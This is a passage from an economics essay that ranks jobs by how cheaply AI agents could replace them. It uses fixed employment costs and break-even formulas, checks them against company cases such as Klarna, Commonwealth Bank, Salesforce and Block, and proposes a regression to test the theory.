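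Halving review time puts the copywriter first. It affects the programmer even more. The programmer's agent would then cost $66,500, far below the $95,500 threshold below which dismissing a current programmer saves money. The programmer stays in fourth place, but the forecast changes from unfilled vacancies to layoffs, so review time is the most important number to measure for this job.

Removing the health premium means the agent is no longer worthwhile for two jobs where it had been slightly cheaper. It also reorders the bottom three jobs, moving the doctor ahead of the programmer and the bookkeeper, but this has no practical meaning because employers would keep the person in all three.

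Neither doubling the insurance cost nor halving the agent's price changes the order. Doubling the insurance cost makes the bookkeeper's agent slightly too expensive. Halving the agent's price lowers the cost of the programmer's agent to $86,000, again low enough for dismissals, and makes renewals by agent slightly cheaper than renewals by doctor. It has little effect on the copywriter because computing is a small part of the total.

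Two assumptions about how employers organize the work matter more than any of these. If the ten sites could share a night desk without an agent, four people could do the work of ten, and the break-even cost would fall from $54,200 to about $21,700 for each original post. The agent would then save only 5 percent, and the night desk would drop from first place to fourth, behind the programmer.

The bookkeeper could overtake the programmer if the firm found someone to do the remaining half of the job part-time, at the same hourly pay and without insurance. The total with an agent would then be $44,100 instead of $62,500. The saving would be 32 percent, though part of it would come from dropping the insurance and not from the agent.

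### Common errors

The programmer's break-even cost for a vacancy includes $7,100 a year for training, so it is easy to count the same amount as a saving when replacing an incumbent, even though the employer has already spent that money. Doing so raises the incumbent's break-even cost from $95,500 to $102,600, above the agent's $98,000, and leads to a false forecast of layoffs when the correct forecast is unfilled vacancies. A forecast that uses the same break-even cost for new and current workers probably contains this mistake.

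Treating proportional taxes as fixed matters only when an employer might cut hours, so the mistake can go unnoticed. Halving a programmer's hours saves about $43,900 in pay and payroll tax, but a forecaster who thinks the tax is fixed will count only $40,800. A supposedly fixed cost that is the same percentage of pay in every job is a sign of this mistake. The doctor is a partial exception because the salary is so far above the Social Security ceiling that a 10 percent pay cut would reduce the $15,000 payroll tax by only about $350.

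If a forecaster omits the cost of human backup, the agent's estimated saving rises from 62 to 82 percent at the night desk and from 42 to 77 percent at the call center. A forecast with this omission usually implies that nobody works there once the agent is in place. A quick way to check for it is to ask who would answer at three in the morning when the agent can't handle a call.

The most damaging error is comparing a worker's whole salary with the cost of an agent that does only part of the job. The doctor costs $294,200 a year and the renewal agent $9,100, so the agent appears to save 97 percent, and the doctor moves from last place in the ranking to first. For the bookkeeper, the apparent saving is 77 percent instead of 3 percent. A forecaster can catch this error by listing all the job's duties and who would do each one after the agent is introduced.

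## Checking the ranking against employers' decisions

A forecast of unfilled vacancies is wrong if the employer dismisses people instead, even if the final number of staff matches the prediction. Forecasters should therefore write down in advance which jobs an employer will cut, how and by when, then compare this with separate figures for hires, resignations, dismissals, transfers and spending on contractors.

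Employers rarely publish those counts, but total headcount allows a rough check. If a workforce shrinks from *N*₀ to *N*₁ over *t* years, the yearly turnover needed to explain the whole fall by non-replacement is

$$k = 1-\left(\frac{N_1}{N_0}\right)^{1/t}$$

If *k* is far above normal turnover for that kind of work, the employer must have dismissed or transferred people too.

Klarna, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, Salesforce and Block have all linked job cuts to AI. Their decisions can help show what form cuts take, but they can't establish that jobs with high fixed costs go first, because a sample of companies that made cuts has no comparison group. Executives' explanations also need checking. Brookings warns that a chief executive can take more pride in blaming AI for layoffs than in admitting to overhiring. Bussewitz (2026) reports in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related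 job cuts wants* that some companies cut jobs to free up money for AI, in which case there may be no agent doing the work.

### Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and Salesforce

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had 5,527 employees at the end of 2022 and 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to its share prospectus. That gives a *k* of 21 percent a year, plausible turnover for a technology company. Chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski credited the fall partly to AI and partly to people leaving during a hiring freeze, according to *瑞典金融科技公司Klarna：AI帮助公司员工人数缩减40%* (2026), an article reposted on the Chinese portal Sina (新浪网). By November 2025 Klarna had 2,907 employees. Shrinking through departures is close to what the theory predicts for existing employees whose training is already paid for.

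Klarna relied heavily on outside contractors for customer service, and it could drop them without severance. In early 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. A year later it was recruiting people again, and Bussewitz reports that its chief executive, Siemiatkowski, acknowledged the cost-cutting had gone too far. The company planned to use remote workers on flexible terms that he compared to Uber's. An employer unsure how long it will need people has good reason to hire them on terms with low fixed costs. Klarna had other problems by August 2026, when it lowered its outlook and announced that its finance and marketing chiefs were leaving (Pizzolato, 2026, *Klarna announces exec departures, lowers outlook*).

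Commonwealth Bank said in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after a new AI voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union replied that call volumes were rising and that managers were having to answer phones. The bank apologized in August and let the workers stay.

The bank's own number should have raised doubts. At six minutes each, 2,000 calls take 200 hours. If staff work 38 hours a week and are busy 77 percent of the time, as at the large desk in the earlier example, that is the work of about seven people. The calls would have had to average about 40 minutes to justify cutting 45 jobs.

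The bank has continued to automate. iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* describes the bank's plan to extend an agent that connects customers to support. iTnews' *CBA to cut 176 technology and engineering roles* reports cuts in July 2026. The bank denied that it was using these cuts to move jobs overseas. Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026) reports another round in September. Cutting technology staff while expanding AI doesn't prove that agents took over their work.

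At the same time, the bank is spending about $90 million over three years on workforce programs. *Commonwealth Bank has mapped every task* (Neely, 2026) reports that the bank has broken every role into tasks and shows employees which other roles they could move into. A successful move can be cheaper than a dismissal followed by an outside hire. For the earlier $50,000 job, a move would save the $8,000 exit cost and perhaps half of the $10,000 cost of hiring and training for the other role.

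Salesforce, an American software company, made the largest claim about customer support. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that AI agents had helped it reduce support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. The company said it no longer needed to actively fill support vacancies and had moved hundreds of people to other work. It had introduced agents on its help site less than a year earlier. If the whole reduction happened in a year and 500 people transferred, it would have taken 39 percent turnover to account for the rest. Either the reduction began before the agents were introduced, turnover was unusually high, or Salesforce also dismissed people. In February 2026 the company reportedly cut fewer than 1,000 more jobs, some of them in its own AI agent business.

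### Block as a hard case

Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, announced in February 2026 that it would cut its workforce from more than 10,000 people to under 6,000. It did this by dismissing employees, most of whom it had already trained. If the sunk costs of hiring and training protect current employees, such dismissals should be rare, especially at a large company, where Oi expected company-specific training to matter most.

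Block's exit costs were high. In its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), the company expected charges of $450 million to $500 million for notice, severance, benefits and share awards. Laid-off employees received 20 weeks' salary plus a week for each year of service, six months of health coverage and $5,000, according to *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (Estrada, 2026). Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, citing Business Insider, reports that the charges had reached $495 million by September and that Block expected to save $800 million to $900 million a year.

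Dividing these amounts by 4,000 gives an exit cost of about $124,000 per person and a yearly saving of about $212,500, so the savings cover the exit cost in seven months. The table is based on the earlier break-even formulas and on the assumptions that the employees would have stayed another four years and that hiring and training each one cost $60,000.

| | Per post, per year |
|---|---|
| Pay and per-worker costs saved | $212,500 |
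| Break-even cost for a new post | $229,400 |
| Break-even cost for an incumbent | $177,600 |

Sunk costs and exit costs together would protect these employees only if replacing their work cost between $177,600 and $229,400 per post. Below $177,600, dismissal saves money. For all 4,000 posts, Block could spend up to $710 million a year on AI and extra supervision, or $118,000 per remaining employee, and still save money. Fixed costs protect incumbents against a small change in the value of their work, but Block's leaders believed the change was very large.

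The dismissals are consistent with the break-even formula but contradict the simpler forecast, drawn from the payroll and Copilot studies, that companies will cut vacancies and mostly keep current staff. Block had started with vacancies before it made the larger cut. It capped its headcount after reaching 13,000 employees in late 2023, and an earlier round of 931 dismissals also closed 748 open roles, according to Layoffcheck's *Block Layoffs*.

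#### Other reasons for the cut

Block's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, attributed the decision to AI tools that let a smaller team do more. But he has also said the company hired too many people during the pandemic. Fortune (2024) quotes him telling staff in late 2023 that the company had grown much faster than its business and revenue. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) describes a restructuring that began in 2024 as the share price lagged. Mascarenhas and Mason (2026) report that up to 10 percent of employees were already at risk in performance reviews weeks before the announcement.

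Investors gave the company another motive. Block had promised that its gross profit growth and adjusted operating margin would add up to at least 40 percent by 2026, according to Fintool. A full year's savings from the cut equal about seven percentage points of margin. The shares rose more than 20 percent in early trading after the announcement, Kurtenbach (2026) reports.

Finance chief Amrita Ahuja told Estrada that critics who blame over-hiring should look at gross profit per employee, which would double to about $2 million in 2026. However, the cut produces most of that increase. If gross profit grows by 18 percent and the workforce shrinks by 40 percent, gross profit per employee rises 97 percent, whether AI replaced the departed workers or the company never needed them.

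Output per engineer has a similar problem. Block's May *Form 8-K* (2026) reports that code changes per engineer rose more than 2.5-fold between January and mid-April. If half of the engineers had been making 80 percent of the changes and Block kept only those, the average would have risen by 60 percent without anyone working faster. That would still leave an increase of more than 50 percent to explain. Block also reports fewer incidents after code changes and says that an AI tool makes 15 percent of changes, with people involved only in the final approval. This is better evidence that AI took over some engineering work, though it comes from a company that promotes its AI strategy to investors.

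Block has not become less profitable since the job cuts. Third-quarter gross profit was 22 percent higher than a year earlier, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the growth in operating income almost entirely to lending and notes rising loan losses. A lender can quickly lend more without hiring many people, and bad loans take time to appear, so two good quarters aren't enough to show whether Block cut too many jobs.

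By December Dorsey was emphasizing a different reason. Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026) reports him saying that a chain of command had been slowing down information. If Block cut managers because a smaller company needs less coordination, no agent took over their work, and a forecaster should not count those jobs as displacement. Most plausibly, AI made a deep cut seem feasible, while over-hiring and investor pressure made it attractive. Block has published nothing that shows how many of the 4,000 jobs were lost to each cause.

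### What a reversal costs

Some employers have found that they still need people. Ford said in June 2026 that it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI quality-control tools fell short. Bussewitz also cites hiring managers in finance, marketing, law and health care who told the staffing firm Robert Half that they had refilled jobs cut because of AI, but finds that nobody knows how common this is. International Business Times' *Businesses Are Learning the Cost of Rehiring AI-Driven Layoffs The Hard Way* (2026) reports that 52 percent of American and British workers in a survey had encountered colleagues returning after AI cuts, often seeking higher pay. That percentage is a poor measure of how many jobs employers refilled, because one returning employee can have hundreds of colleagues.

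The risk of having to reverse a dismissal further protects current workers. In the $50,000 job, keeping the current worker costs $62,000 a year. An agent at $57,000 saves $5,000 a year, which over four years is worth about $9,700 after the exit cost. If the agent fails after six months, the employer has saved $2,500 but paid $8,000 for the dismissal and $10,000 to hire and train a replacement. If the replacement also wants 10 percent more pay, that adds about $15,000 over the rest of the four years, for a total loss of about $30,500. Dismissal is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below 24 percent. With an agent at $50,000, the limit rises to 56 percent.

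Leaving a vacancy empty is much cheaper to reverse than dismissing workers, since the employer pays only the hiring cost it had postponed. This is another reason to start with vacancies when an agent is unproven. Commonwealth Bank's reversal cost it little because the 45 workers had not yet left.

### Why protected jobs disappear in bursts

The gap between the break-even costs for vacancies and incumbents delays dismissals, but the delay can be short. In the $50,000 job, the break-even cost is $64,800 for a vacancy and $59,700 for an incumbent. An agent's cost takes 19 months to cross that gap if it falls by 5 percent a year, and between four and five months if it falls by 20 percent a year. Everyone with similar pay and tenure then loses this protection at about the same time.

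Layoffs also have fixed costs of their own. Each round takes legal work and management time, and it frightens the people who stay. Ahuja told Estrada that Block chose one large cut over a series of small ones partly because of morale. Let *J* be the fixed cost of a round, *y* the number of posts that become unnecessary each month after allowing for resignations, and *b* the monthly cost of keeping one unnecessary worker. With a round every *τ* months, the average monthly cost is *J*/*τ* + *ybτ*/2, which is lowest when

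$$\tau = \sqrt{\frac{2J}{yb}}$$

If a round of layoffs costs $500,000 and two posts become unnecessary every month, each costing $5,000 a month to keep, the cheapest policy is to dismiss 20 people every ten months. Job losses would then look sudden even though the technology was improving steadily.

Jobs that survive one large cut can still be cut later if the tools keep improving. Dorsey warned in February that repeated rounds of layoffs destroy morale and trust, but on November 4 Block told more employees in customer operations, risk operations and content that it was eliminating their roles. According to Baller Alert, Block mentioned better tools for routine tasks in its internal notice but did not mention AI specifically.

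#### Recessions and earlier technologies

A recession can also push workers over the threshold. Fixed costs can delay a job loss until a recession and then keep the company from refilling the job when demand recovers. The technician in the first example had to produce $66,770 a year to be worth hiring but only $60,000 to be worth keeping. Suppose competition from agents lowers the value of the technician's work by 6 percent, to about $62,760. The company keeps the technician. A recession then lowers the value by another 6 percent, to about $59,000, and the technician loses the job. When demand recovers, the work is again worth about $62,760, which is too little to justify hiring anyone.

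The history of office and factory automation in the United States fits this pattern. In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020), Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that essentially all of the fall in routine employment since the 1980s happened during economic downturns. In earlier decades these jobs had come back after recessions, and their failure to do so since then accounts for the slow recovery of total employment.

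In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2018), Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn used job advertisements to show that employers raised their education and experience requirements more in cities that the 2007–09 recession hit harder. The difference lasted through at least 2015 and was accompanied by more investment in technology. Employers can be choosier when there are many applicants, but that alone would not explain why the higher requirements outlasted the recession.

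Evidence from other countries is less supportive. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2017), in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, found that outside the United States, industries more exposed to automation generally did not recover jobs more slowly. Strict dismissal laws might spread job losses over a longer period, but the recession pattern may also depend on something particular to the American economy.

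The United States has had no recession since AI agents came into common use, so nobody has been able to test the prediction on agents. Brookings finds that the mix of occupations has changed at about the same pace since ChatGPT as it did in the early years of commercial computers and the internet. Information Age's *NAB cutting 2,500 staff amid 'rapid technological change'* (2026) reports that National Australia Bank is cutting 2,500 staff, most of them before Christmas, which may be a burst. One bank's decision is weak evidence, but a forecaster could track whether those jobs return.

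### Two rival predictors

Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, argues that the number of tasks in a job and the elasticity of demand (how strongly sales respond to price) matter more than exposure. If AI lets each worker produce 25 percent more and prices fall to match, employment changes by a factor of 1.25^(*ε*−1), where *ε* is the elasticity. Employment falls by 11 percent if the elasticity is 0.5 and rises by 25 percent if it is 2.

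The argument about tasks builds on a model by Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb in which one badly done task spoils the whole product. Output is the quality of every task multiplied together, and quality is proportional to the time a worker spends on the task. If a machine takes over one of five tasks, the worker has 25 percent more time for each of the other four, which raises their combined contribution by a factor of 1.25⁴, or 2.44. Output rises even if the machine does its task only 41 percent as well as the worker did. The assumption that quality keeps rising in proportion to time is generous, but the model explains why partial automation can make a worker more valuable.

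Automating the last remaining task, by contrast, saves the whole salary. Companies should therefore invest most in automating jobs with only a few tasks, and Imas worries more about truck drivers than about consultants. This is much the same as the whole-worker problem. Both approaches put the family doctor last among the six jobs in the earlier table and a call-center job fairly early.

The cost ranking and Imas's account differ on the junior programmer. In the cost ranking, the agent saves little because the comparison is between ways of doing a fixed amount of programming. On Imas's account, a programmer with many connected tasks could become more productive, and cheaper software could create enough demand to raise employment. Fixed costs also separate jobs that are the same on Imas's account, such as those of two clerks with identical tasks, only one of whom has health insurance. The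 theories are compatible here, since Imas agrees that companies automate more when labor costs rise.

A reader commenting under the article argues that if companies wait until only one task is left to automate, jobs will disappear abruptly after years in which workers became more valuable. Fixed costs should also cause job losses to come in bursts, but hiring should fall before dismissals rise. If dismissals rise without an earlier fall in hiring, the number of tasks would be the better explanation.

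Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, asks whether a job matters enough to be worth automating. *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a model of an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), in which computing power is the scarce resource. The economy eventually automates all "bottleneck" work, such as producing energy and advancing science, because growth depends on it. People may keep doing "supplementary" work, which includes customer support, hospitality and design.

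Restrepo's model and the cost ranking both compare a worker with the cost of the computing that could replace them, but they give different results for customer support. The night desk ranked first on cost and the call center third, and Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and Salesforce all tried automating support early. For now, computing costs too little to protect these jobs from automation. In the earlier example, the vendor's fee would have to rise more than fourfold before the agent stopped saving money at the call center and almost tenfold at the night desk, but only 37 percent for the programmer.

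A job's importance to economic growth is therefore a poor guide to which agents employers will buy next year. This doesn't refute Restrepo's model, which concerns a distant economy where computing has far more valuable uses.

### The missing test

A direct test would check whether AI exposure reduces hiring more in jobs with high fixed costs. For occupation *j* at firm *f* in quarter *t*, a researcher could estimate

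$$Y_{jft} = \beta_1 E_j P_t + \beta_2 C_{jf} P_t + \beta_3 E_j C_{jf} P_t + \alpha_{jf} + \gamma_{ft} + e_{jft}$$

*Y* is the number of hires per 100 workers or, in a second regression, the number of separations. *E* is exposure and *C* is one of the fixed costs, both measured before agents became available, in standard deviations from the average. *P* is 0 before agents became available and 1 afterward. The *α* terms control for lasting differences between jobs, the *γ* terms control for anything that affects the whole firm, such as a hiring freeze, and *e* is the error.

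The important number is *β*₃, the coefficient on the product of exposure and fixed costs. If *β*₁ is −0.5 and *β*₃ is −0.3, one standard deviation more exposure reduces quarterly hiring by 0.5 per 100 workers in a job with average fixed costs, and by 0.8 in a job whose fixed costs are one standard deviation higher. Testing the rival theories requires separate product terms.

| Theory | Product with exposure | Hires | Dismissals |
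|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring and training costs matter | Hiring and training cost | − | 0, or − if the agent might fail |
| Per-worker costs matter | Per-worker cost | − | + |
| Exit costs matter | Exit cost | − or 0 | − |
| Only exposure matters | Any fixed cost | 0 | 0 |
| Jobs with many tasks are safer (Imas) | Number of tasks | + | − |
| Elastic demand saves jobs (Imas) | Elasticity of demand | + | − |
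| Important work goes first (Restrepo) | Importance to growth | − | + |

The predictions about dismissals are more revealing than those about hiring, because training costs and per-worker costs both reduce hiring, but only per-worker costs should increase dismissals. The second regression should use dismissals instead of total separations where the data allow, because total separations include resignations, which fall when hiring does.

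No published study appears to have estimated these products for AI. The payroll study has data on exposure, hires and separations but not on each job's fixed costs. The most promising first step would be to combine recent payroll data with the insurer losses that Gao and colleagues used. Those losses raise one employer's per-worker costs without changing what AI can do.

A researcher would also have to add exposure times pay and exposure times education to the regression, because jobs that are expensive to train for tend to pay well and employ graduates. The researcher could then check the result by running the same regression on data from 2015 to 2019, with an invented start date for agents. If *β*₃ is negative there too, something other than AI agents is making it negative.
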